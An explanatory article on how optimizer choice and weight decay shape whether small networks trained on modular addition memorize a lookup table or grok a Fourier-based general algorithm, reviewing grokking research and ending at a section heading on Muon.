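# How Optimizer Design Affects Whether Neural Networks Learn Algorithms or Memorize

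## What is the difference between learning an algorithm and memorizing a table?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match a set of example answers. At each step, a computer calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the error on the examples would rise if that weight increased. The optimizer is the method for turning the gradient into a change in the weights. Many settings of the weights match the same examples. Some compute the rule behind the examples, while others only reproduce the examples, and the choice of optimizer may affect which kind training reaches. Most research on this uses small networks and exact tasks, because researchers can then check what the trained network computes.

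Addition modulo 97, a typical task, means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97, so 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 input pairs. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on a random 40% of them, about 3,760 pairs, and holds back the rest. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 13 comes after 12. The network can reach a perfect training score in two ways. Its weights can store the 3,760 answers one by one, as a lookup table, or they can compute the sum, which is the general solution. A network with a few hundred thousand weights has more than enough capacity to store the table.

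Testing the network on the held-back pairs distinguishes the two. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs that the network answers correctly. A pure lookup table scores near chance, which is about 1% with 97 possible answers, while the general solution scores 100%.

A network that has only memorized its training pairs can still get an intermediate score on held-out pairs, because a + b equals b + a. Some networks begin by adding the contributions of the two inputs together, so they must give the same answer to (3, 8) and (8, 3). With 40% of the pairs in training, a lookup table in such a network would answer about 40% of the held-out pairs correctly, because their mirror images were in the training set. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a small network that added numbers modulo 23. At the end of its memorizing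 phase, the network answered the training pairs and their mirror images correctly and failed on every pair that was not in the training set in either order.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported that a network can switch from a memorized table to an algorithm long after it has fitted its training data. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on held-out entries barely rose until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach a similar level. They called this late jump grokking. The grokking delay is the number of steps between fitting the training data and answering correctly on unseen inputs.

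Power and colleagues set up that run as an extreme case to show how late the jump can come. *Exploring Grokking* (Hu, Zhou and Yu, 2024), a small replication, reports more typical figures for addition modulo 97. Trained on 30% of the pairs, the transformer fitted the training set in about 200 steps but reached full held-out accuracy only at about step 9,100. Trained on 15%, it did not generalize within 25,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

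The amount of training data strongly affects how long generalization takes. On another of their tasks, composing rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near the lower limit of 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. On some tables, the network failed to generalize. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the entries. Grokking therefore depends on the settings, and long training does not guarantee it.

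### What the general solution looks like inside

High held-out accuracy shows that a network has some general method, but not which one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a trained network to identify its method. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the pairs. It had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by rotation.

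In the first layer the network turns each input a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The middle layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

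The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here exactly when c is the remainder of a + b. The network computes this cosine for each candidate c at several frequencies, adds the results, and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

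The whole calculation is easy to do by hand modulo 5. If a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. At frequency k = 1, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. These add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting one full turn, which is the angle for 2. Frequency k = 2 works the same way with 144 degrees per unit.

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
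| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but adding a second widens its lead over the runner-up from 0.69 to 2.5. The gain is bigger with a larger modulus. At frequency 14 modulo 113, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel when added. The network in the study used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

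Removing parts of the network provides evidence that it works this way. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the network's loss, the error that training reduces, fell by half. When they deleted only those ten directions, the loss was worse than for uniform guessing. In four more runs from different random starting weights, the network learned the same method with other frequencies, three or four per run. "The general solution" is therefore a family of weight settings that share an algorithm.

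He and colleagues worked out how hundreds of imperfect neurons in a two-layer network combine to give a reliable answer. Each neuron settles on one frequency, and its output contains the useful cosine plus unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase, the point on the circle where its wave starts. If the phases are spread evenly, most of the unwanted terms cancel. They proved that when neurons square their input, two false peaks remain, at the remainders of 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one. In the example modulo 5, these fall on 1 and 3. The right answer still wins, with final scores proportional to 1.5 for the right answer, 0.25 for each false peak and −1 for the other two candidates.

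### Both solutions in one network

Once they knew the frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how much of the network's performance came from each kind of solution. One of their measures is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the five frequencies from the output. It stays low as long as the network relies on stored answers. The other is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, which falls as the circuit takes shape. They distinguished three phases:

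- *Memorization*, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss falls, and deleting the five frequencies makes no difference to it.
- *Circuit formation*, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The circuit grows and the network leans on it more and more, even for the training pairs. Training loss and held-out loss both stay flat.
- *Cleanup*, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The stored answers fade from the weights, and held-out loss suddenly drops.

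The sudden jump in accuracy thus comes at the end of a gradual change. For thousands of epochs, the same weights held both a working lookup table and a partly built circuit, and the remnants of the table spoiled the answers on unseen pairs. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a simpler task, determining whether the first three digits of a string contain an odd number of 1s. Most weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other. Accuracy jumped once weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, had removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits.

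The two kinds of solution may be less distinct than these phases suggest. In the network that He and colleagues studied, the memorizing weights were already a distorted version of the Fourier solution, with every frequency growing at once. The network generalized when one frequency per neuron kept growing and weight decay pruned the rest.

### Four rules for changing the weights

The matrix $W_t$ is one of the network's weight matrices at step $t$, $G_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to $W_t$, and the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the step size.

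Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples and moves the weights against it. With momentum, it moves them against a running sum of gradients:

$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta B_t$$

The momentum matrix $B_t$ starts at zero, and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade from it.

Adam gives each weight its own step size. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined it by two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

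$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(G_t - M_{t-1}), \qquad V_t = V_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(G_t \odot G_t - V_{t-1})$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the square root and division also work entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how much past gradients count in the averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing $M_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $V_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is an exponent, and the results are $\hat M_t$ and $\hat V_t$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides the average gradient by its typical size, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about $\eta$ per step whether that gradient is large or small.

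AdamW is Adam with weight decay:

$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda) W_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat V_t}+\epsilon}$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced this form in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). The older method adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then divides the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW applies the decay outside the division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with AdamW, as Power and colleagues did in most of their experiments.

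Muon, which dates from 2024, works on a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix $B$ splits into $P\Sigma Q^\top$, where the columns of $Q$ are input directions, the columns of $P$ are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the strength of each pairing. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to one, an operation called orthogonalization:

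$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad U_t = \mathrm{Orth}(B_t) = PQ^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda) W_t - \eta U_t$$

In practice, Muon approximates $PQ^\top$ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, a short series of matrix multiplications. The first version of Muon had no weight decay. Current versions have weight decay and a factor that adjusts the step to the shape of the matrix (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026, *MeqMuon*). *MeqMuon* lists Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large language models trained with Muon.

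Muon applies only to the matrices of the hidden layers. In PyTorch's version, a standard optimizer such as AdamW trains the embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into numbers. This matters for any comparison on small networks. In modular addition, the embedding holds the sines and cosines of the inputs, so when a network is "trained with Muon" in this way, AdamW trains part of its Fourier circuit.

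### One gradient, three different steps

A small example shows how far apart these rules are. Suppose the first gradient of a 2-by-2 weight matrix is

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ 4.95 & 5.05 \end{bmatrix} = 10 \cdot \tfrac12 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac12 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 10 and 0.1. The strong direction concerns the sum of the two inputs and the weak one their difference. At the first step there are no earlier gradients to average, so each rule reduces to a simple operation on $G$. (AdamW takes Adam's step and shrinks the weights as well.)

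| Optimizer | First step, up to the factor −η | Strength along the strong direction | Strength along the weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | $G$ itself | 10 | 0.1 |
| Adam | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$ | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$ | 1 | 1 |

SGD moves a hundred times further along the strong direction than along the weak one. Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, which leaves only the signs. All four are positive, so its step is the all-ones matrix, which has no component along the weak direction. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which moves equally far along both. Approximating that step with five Newton–Schulz iterations and the usual coefficients gives almost the same balance, with both singular values at about 0.70.

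*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) tests optimizers between SGD and Muon that raise the singular values to a power p, where p = 1 leaves them unchanged and p = 0 gives Muon. With p = ½, the ratio between the two directions in the example would be 10 to 1, and with p = ¼ it would be about 3 to 1.

Adam does not always miss weak directions. A gradient with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the same singular values, but Adam's first step is then the identity, the same as Muon's. Unlike Muon's, Adam's behaviour depends on how the directions line up with individual weights. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that, without averaging over time, each rule takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but the rules measure size differently. Gradient descent uses the step's ordinary length, Adam uses its largest single entry, and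 Muon-type methods use its largest singular value.

### Why the training loss cannot decide

The training loss depends only on the network's answers to the training pairs, and a lookup table and a circuit that computes the answers both get those right. The usual loss function keeps falling slightly as the network's scores move further apart, but scaling up the output weights spreads the scores for a lookup table as well as for a circuit. In the run that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, training loss stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network switched from the lookup table to the circuit.

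If the loss does not determine which solution a network learns, something else must, and the path the weights take during training is an obvious candidate. The existence of a good solution does not mean that training will find it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point about modular addition, which Fourier features can represent. Pearce and colleagues offer one theory of why memorization tends to come first, which is that there may be far more ways to store a training set than to compute its rule.

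Power and colleagues found an early hint that the update rule matters. On the task with rearrangements of five objects, they compared training methods that differed in batch size, learning rate, added noise and weight decay. Every method reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but their held-out accuracies differed widely after 100,000 steps. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most of the other methods. However, all of the methods were variants of Adam, so the comparison doesn't show what a differently built rule such as Muon would do.

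The starting weights also affect which circuit a network learns. He and colleagues showed that, when the random starting weights are small, the frequency a neuron ends up with depends on which frequency began with a large amplitude and well-matched phases. Two runs with the same optimizer can therefore end in different circuits, and if two optimizers are compared using one run each, a difference between them may come from the starting weights alone.

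## Why does weight decay favour the general solution, and how long does it take?

Weight decay shrinks every part of the network, including both the lookup table and the general solution, unless the gradient pushes the weights back up. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay favours the general solution because that solution does the same job with smaller weights.

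Once a network answers every training pair correctly, larger weights still lower the loss slightly by widening the right answer's lead over the other candidates. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and they settle where the two effects balance. If the network contains both a lookup table and a circuit for the general solution, either can produce this lead. The circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces the same lead with a smaller weight norm. Weight decay therefore favours relying on the circuit instead of the table, since this keeps the training loss low with smaller weights.

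The jump in accuracy comes late only if the circuit is also slower to learn than the table. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed sets of answers, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training pairs. Gradient descent adjusted only how strongly each set contributed. Held-out loss fell after a delay when the correct set grew more slowly and needed smaller weights to produce the same output. When the correct set needed larger weights, held-out loss stayed high, and when both sets grew equally fast, there was no delay.

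### Memorizing costs more as the dataset grows

A lookup table needs extra weight for every pair it stores, whereas a circuit that computes the sum already covers new pairs. As the dataset grows, the table should become less efficient, while the circuit's efficiency should stay the same. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. These networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same score as the dataset grew. Networks whose scores came almost entirely from the Fourier directions needed the same norm at every dataset size. But individual runs varied a lot, and the most efficient tables were more efficient than some of the circuits.

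If the table needs larger weights as the dataset grows and the circuit does not, there must be a critical dataset size at which both need equally large weights. Below that size, weight decay should favour the table. A network that has learned the general solution could therefore lose it again if training continued on a small enough dataset. This predicted effect, called ungrokking, had not been tested before. When a network trained on the complete addition table modulo 113 was then trained on only a small part of it, accuracy on the removed pairs dropped to nearly zero if that part was below a certain size. The smaller dataset contained no new examples that could have overwritten the old ones.

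The drop came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory predicts this too, because it compares the two solutions only by their weight norms. Stronger decay speeds up the switch but does not change which solution has the smaller norm.

Their other prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy when weight decay penalizes the two solutions about equally. They trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least 6 ended this way, one of them levelling off at 83%. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and some of the six might also have generalized with more training.

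The theory also allows semi-grokking without requiring it. In the simplified model, running a circuit at strength $s$ takes a weight norm of $P s^{1/\kappa}$. Here $P$ is its norm at strength 1, and $\kappa$ corresponds roughly to the number of layers that must grow together. If the general circuit (G) and the memorizing table (M) share the work, the total squared norm is

$$P_G^2\, s_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\, s_M^{2/\kappa}$$

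If a table needs four times the squared norm that the circuit needs for the same output, then with κ = 1 the total squared norm is lowest when the circuit produces 80% of the output and the table produces 20%. With κ = 3, any split has a higher squared norm than using the circuit alone, so no mixture remains.

### The delay law

Efficiency explains why weight decay favours the general solution, but not how long the change takes. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) estimated the speed from the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held at a series of fixed values and plotted training and held-out loss against it. Training loss is high at very small norms and near zero at larger ones, so its curve is L-shaped. Held-out loss is lowest at intermediate norms, so its curve is U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data long before it generalizes,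 because weight decay must first reduce its norm to the intermediate range.

Liu and colleagues doubled the usual starting weights in a test where one small network learned to imitate another. The network never generalized without weight decay, did so slowly with weak decay, and quickly with strong decay. When they halved the starting weights, it generalized fast at every level of decay. Enlarged starting weights also produced grokking on a set of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Arithmetic tasks show grokking even with ordinary starting weights, which they attribute to the way the network represents the numbers. It needs large weights to fit the answers before it has a useful representation, and much smaller ones afterwards.

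The time this takes follows from the AdamW rule if the training gradient is zero after memorization. Each step then only multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay. After $n$ steps the weight norm has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{-\eta\lambda n}$, and its square, $V$, by

$$\frac{V_n}{V_{\text{mem}}} = (1-\eta\lambda)^{2n} \approx e^{-2\eta\lambda n}$$

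If the network memorizes at $V_{\text{mem}}$ and generalizes at $V_{\text{post}}$, the grokking delay is

$$n = \frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}$$

The assumption of a zero gradient is doubtful for AdamW, which can take full-sized steps even when the gradient is tiny.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how the delay depends on weight decay. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs per setting. All ten runs grokked at each of the four weight decays below. The measured delays are calculated from the adjusted times they report.

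| Decay λ | $V_{\text{mem}}$ | $V_{\text{post}}$ | Delay from the law (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10,272 | 970 | 3,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,400 | 2,150 |
| 1.0 | 2,648 | 266 | 1,150 | 990 |

The law is accurate to within about 25% in all four cases, although it has no adjustable constant. It needs the norm from the end of the run, so this is a check on finished runs, not a forecast.

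Truong and colleagues write the law without the factor of 2, even though their V is the squared norm. Their version would give delays about twice as long as the measured ones, and the shrinking times they calculate for other moduli match the version with the 2. The missing factor also affects their conclusion that AdamW accelerates the effect of decay. They based it on V approaching its final level at a rate of about 0.0014 per step, which is faster than ηλ = 0.001. But decay alone shrinks a squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002, so the weights shrank more slowly than under decay alone, as one would expect if the gradient was still keeping some of them from shrinking.

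### Where the law fails

The law is less accurate when the learning rate or the task changes. At a decay of 1.0, cutting the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should lengthen the delay about twentyfold if the norms stay similar. Instead, the average time to grok rose roughly 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000, and one of the five runs at the lowest rate did not grok.

The law also mispredicts the delay for multiplication modulo 97, which was about 3,300 steps, three and a half times as long as for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute the longer delay to a larger norm ratio. But under the law, the delay depends only on the logarithm of that ratio, so the predicted delay is about 1,600 steps, just a fifth longer than the prediction for addition. Something other than the shrinking of the weights must have taken up much of the time.

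None of the runs with a weight decay of 0.01 or 0.001 grokked within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that decay this weak creates no gap between the norms, but their runs were too short to show that. With a norm ratio like those in the table, the law predicts a delay of about 100,000 steps at 0.01 and a million at 0.001. At 0.01, V had fallen by 19% by the end of training, compared with the 26% that decay alone would have produced over 15,000 steps. These networks may still have been moving toward grokking when the runs ended.

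Strong decay causes a different failure. At a weight decay of 2.0, only three of ten runs grokked, after an average of about 44,000 steps, and at 5.0 none did. In the runs at 2.0, V was about 600 both at memorization and at the end, so the law predicts no delay. It assumes the network can first build up large weights to memorize, and then lose them.

SGD failed even at a weight decay of 1.0 when it used the same learning rate as AdamW. The network's weights shrank almost to zero before it had fitted the training data, because SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient and were too small at this learning rate to offset the decay. The comparison did not test SGD with a learning rate chosen for it.

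### Holding the weight norm fixed

When the weight norm falls during grokking, the fall could be a cause of grokking or a by-product. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by controlling the norm directly, mostly in a small two-layer perceptron, which has no attention, trained with AdamW.

In ordinary training with a fixed modulus and weight decay, this network generalized at nearly the same weight norm, which is called the critical norm. For addition modulo 59 with a decay of 1.0, it was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the training set held 30% or 65% of the pairs. With a decay of 3, it stayed near 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to generalize changed sevenfold. The critical norm falls as decay gets stronger and rises with the modulus.

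They then rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the total norm at a chosen multiple of the critical norm. The table gives the median number of steps to grok over 16 runs.

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × critical | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 × critical | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × critical | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × critical | 27,925 | 16,893 |

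The network grokked at every norm, so it does not have to cross the critical norm to grok. But grokking took much longer when the norm was held higher. Up to 1.25 times the critical norm, the time grew exponentially, roughly doubling for every extra 10%. At the highest norm, the network had still not grokked after 20,000 steps, so an experimenter who stopped then would have concluded that this norm prevents grokking.

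The norm had to stay high to have this effect. When they rescaled the weights only once, the time to grok stayed within about 15% of normal, because the optimizer soon restored the usual norm. Small starting weights made little difference for the same reason. At low norms, the speed-up was no greater than with stronger decay. The clearest evidence that the norm itself matters is therefore the long delays at high norms, which no decay setting could reproduce.

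Circuit efficiency can explain why the network still moves to the general solution when the total norm cannot fall. At a fixed norm, the general circuit gives the correct answer a larger lead than the memorized table does, so shifting norm from the table to the circuit lowers the loss. At a high norm the loss is already very low, so switching reduces it less. This is consistent with the longer wait, but nobody has derived the exponential relationship from it.

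The result depends on whether the size of the weights affects the network's output. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the intermediate values to a standard size and so cancels the scale of the weights before it. In such a model, Truong, Doan and colleagues found no consistent total norm at grokking. Only the output matrix, which comes after the last normalization, had a consistent norm, and holding that norm high delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. When they removed the normalization, the exponential relationship returned and was about twice as steep as in the perceptron.

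Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) found in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that the position of the normalization also matters. A transformer generalized fastest when they normalized only the inputs to its feed-forward layer. Without this normalization, the layer relied heavily on the size of its inputs to fit the training pairs. When they normalized only the values that determine where attention goes, the network did not generalize within 10,000 epochs.

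### Why a decay of 3 works in one network and 2 fails in another

The perceptron grokked at a weight decay of 3, and faster at decays up to 8. The transformer that Truong, Truong and colleagues trained mostly failed at 2, although both networks used the same optimizer and the same usual learning rate. Neither paper explains the difference, but the training setups suggest a reason.

An AdamW step moves a weight by about η when its gradient is steady, while decay removes ηλ times the weight. The two cancel when the weight reaches about 1/λ, which is 0.5 at a decay of 2 and 0.2 at a decay of 5. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps partly cancel each other, and the weight settles at a lower value. Each transformer step used 512 random pairs, so the gradients varied from step to step. Each perceptron step used the whole training set, which removes this noise and allows larger weights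 under the same decay. The perceptron also had no decay on its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs.

The norms fit this explanation. The perceptron still had a squared norm of about 2,400 when it grokked with a weight decay of 3, compared with about 600 for the transformer with a weight decay of 2. But the two networks also differ in size, architecture and modulus. Training the transformer on the full training set at each step would test the explanation directly. Whatever the explanation, the same decay coefficient can be moderate in one set-up and too strong in another.

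### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does, and that the two effects add together.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) propose in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that many networks without weight decay fail to grok because of rounding errors. The usual loss function turns the network's scores into probabilities with the softmax, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it at 1. So once the right answer's score leads every other score by more than about 16, the other exponentials are too small relative to the right answer's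 to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the right answer's score no longer gets a gradient.

Without decay, the scores keep growing until this happens. After the network has fitted the training data, most of the gradient goes into scaling up all the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues found that held-out accuracy stopped improving when the rounding errors set in, and that 64-bit arithmetic postponed the stop. They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly:

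$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

With this change, a perceptron trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, whereas it had stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax. Its weight norm rose substantially while it generalized, so grokking does not require a shrinking norm.

In another test, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, and the network generalized without the long delay. On this account, decay helps because it keeps the scores small enough for the rest of the gradient to keep training the network. This is compatible with the efficiency argument, since decay may both keep learning going and favour the more efficient solution. The experiments with the modified softmax show only that the network can reach the general solution without decay.

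### From lazy to feature learning

Another explanation for the delay is that the network changes how it learns. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network's internal features barely change, and it learns only how to combine them. In rich training, also called feature learning, the features change too. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalize.

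To control laziness, they multiplied the network's output by a constant α. A larger α lets small changes in the weights have large effects on the output, so the features need to change less. With SGD and a squared-error loss, multiplying the output by α also makes the gradient about α² times larger, so they divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps the same size.

Singh and colleagues show that this correction backfires with AdamW and the usual loss for classification. With $m$ and $v$ for Adam's two running averages, the factor α largely cancels out:

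$$\eta\,\frac{\alpha m}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 v}} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

AdamW's steps already have the right size, so dividing the learning rate by α² makes them too small. AdamW also multiplies the decay by the learning rate, so with α = 10 each step applies only a hundredth of the decay. The delay law would then predict a delay a hundred times as long for the same norm ratio, whether or not the network had become lazier.

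In the experiments, a larger α made the transformer generalize later with the corrected learning rate but sooner with a constant one. Singh and colleagues measured the features directly and found that they changed throughout training, including before generalization. This is evidence against an early lazy phase in small transformers trained with AdamW on modular addition. It does not refute the results with SGD and squared error, where the correction is appropriate.

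### Does decay shrink the table or build the circuit?

In the delay law, decay only shrinks the weights. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that decay also causes the network to learn new features. The theory covers networks trained with squared error in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

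Decay prevents such a network from matching its targets exactly, even when it picks the right answer for every training pair. The remaining error differs between patterns in the data. Let Λ be the strength of a pattern in the network's current features, meaning how easily a small change in the weights alters the output along that pattern. With two layers and features that stay fixed, the fraction of the pattern that the network fails to reproduce is

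$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

Here λ is the decay after a rescaling that accounts for the size of the loss. With λ = 0.01, a pattern of strength 1 is missing about 2% of its target, while one of strength 0.02 is missing half. The largest relative errors are therefore in the patterns that the current features represent worst. Those errors continue to produce gradients, which can strengthen the missing features. In the simplified theory, each pattern changes according to

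$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} = 2\lambda\left(\frac{a y}{\Lambda+2\lambda} - \Lambda\right)$$

The number $y$ measures how much of the pattern is in the correct answers, and $a$ measures how strongly the remaining error changes the features. A pattern absent from the correct answers has $y = 0$ and fades. The Fourier patterns of modular addition have a positive $y$, so they grow towards a stable level.

The same equation shows why both weak and strong decay can fail. When decay is weak, the factor 2λ in front makes every change slow, so the time required is proportional to 1/(ηλ). Strong decay lowers the level at which growth stops. If $ay = 1$, a pattern's strength settles at about 0.90 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.41 for λ = 1. If the network needed a strength of 0.5 to answer unseen pairs correctly, it would never reach it with λ = 1. With even stronger decay, it could not fit the training data either.

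Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 perceptrons on addition modulo 23 with SGD, each with a different combination of learning rate (η) and weight decay (λ). The region where networks grokked had the predicted shape, and held-out accuracy began to rise after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 small transformers showed a similar pattern. However, the theory did not predict the actual times. To match the boundary between memorizing and grokking, they had to fit several constants, including one that multiplied the predicted times by about 25.

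The timing also cannot show that decay works by changing the features because, as they point out, linear models with fixed features can generalize late too, with delays that also scale as 1/(ηλ). Better evidence comes from an experiment with 40 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights and training data, but for the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, one had an extra loss term that pushed its features towards those of a network trained earlier on the same task. It reached 50% held-out accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for its partner. Learning these features early therefore shortened the delay, even though the extra term had been removed long before the network generalized. The experiment does not test whether decay is what normally produces these features.

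Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tracked the features of 20 small networks trained with weight decay and a simplified form of Muon's updates. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a range chosen in advance, every network kept a perfect training score and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. At intervals, they also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did, so the features were good enough to generalize well before the network's own output was as accurate.

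In the run that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, the circuit also formed before the lookup table faded. The delay law describes only the fading, so if the circuit for a task takes longer to form, the delay can be much longer than the law predicts from the norms. This may have happened with multiplication.

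## Do some optimizers reach the general solution sooner, and do they keep it?

An optimizer that builds the general circuit faster could shorten the grokking delay even at the same weight decay. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on seven small tasks, mostly arithmetic modulo 97, though its table lists only six. It also varied the function that turns the network's scores into probabilities, using softmax, a slower-growing function from Prieto and colleagues, and sparsemax, which sets some probabilities to exactly zero. Averaged over all combinations, held-out accuracy reached 95% after 153.09 epochs with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon.

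This average is little help in identifying where the gain comes from. Tveit and colleagues gave both optimizers the same weight decay coefficient but report no learning rates, so the decay per step is unknown. They also give no results for individual tasks. They attribute the gain to several features of Muon, including the orthogonalized step and a factor that adjusts the step to the shape of each matrix.

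### Which part of Muon gives the speed?

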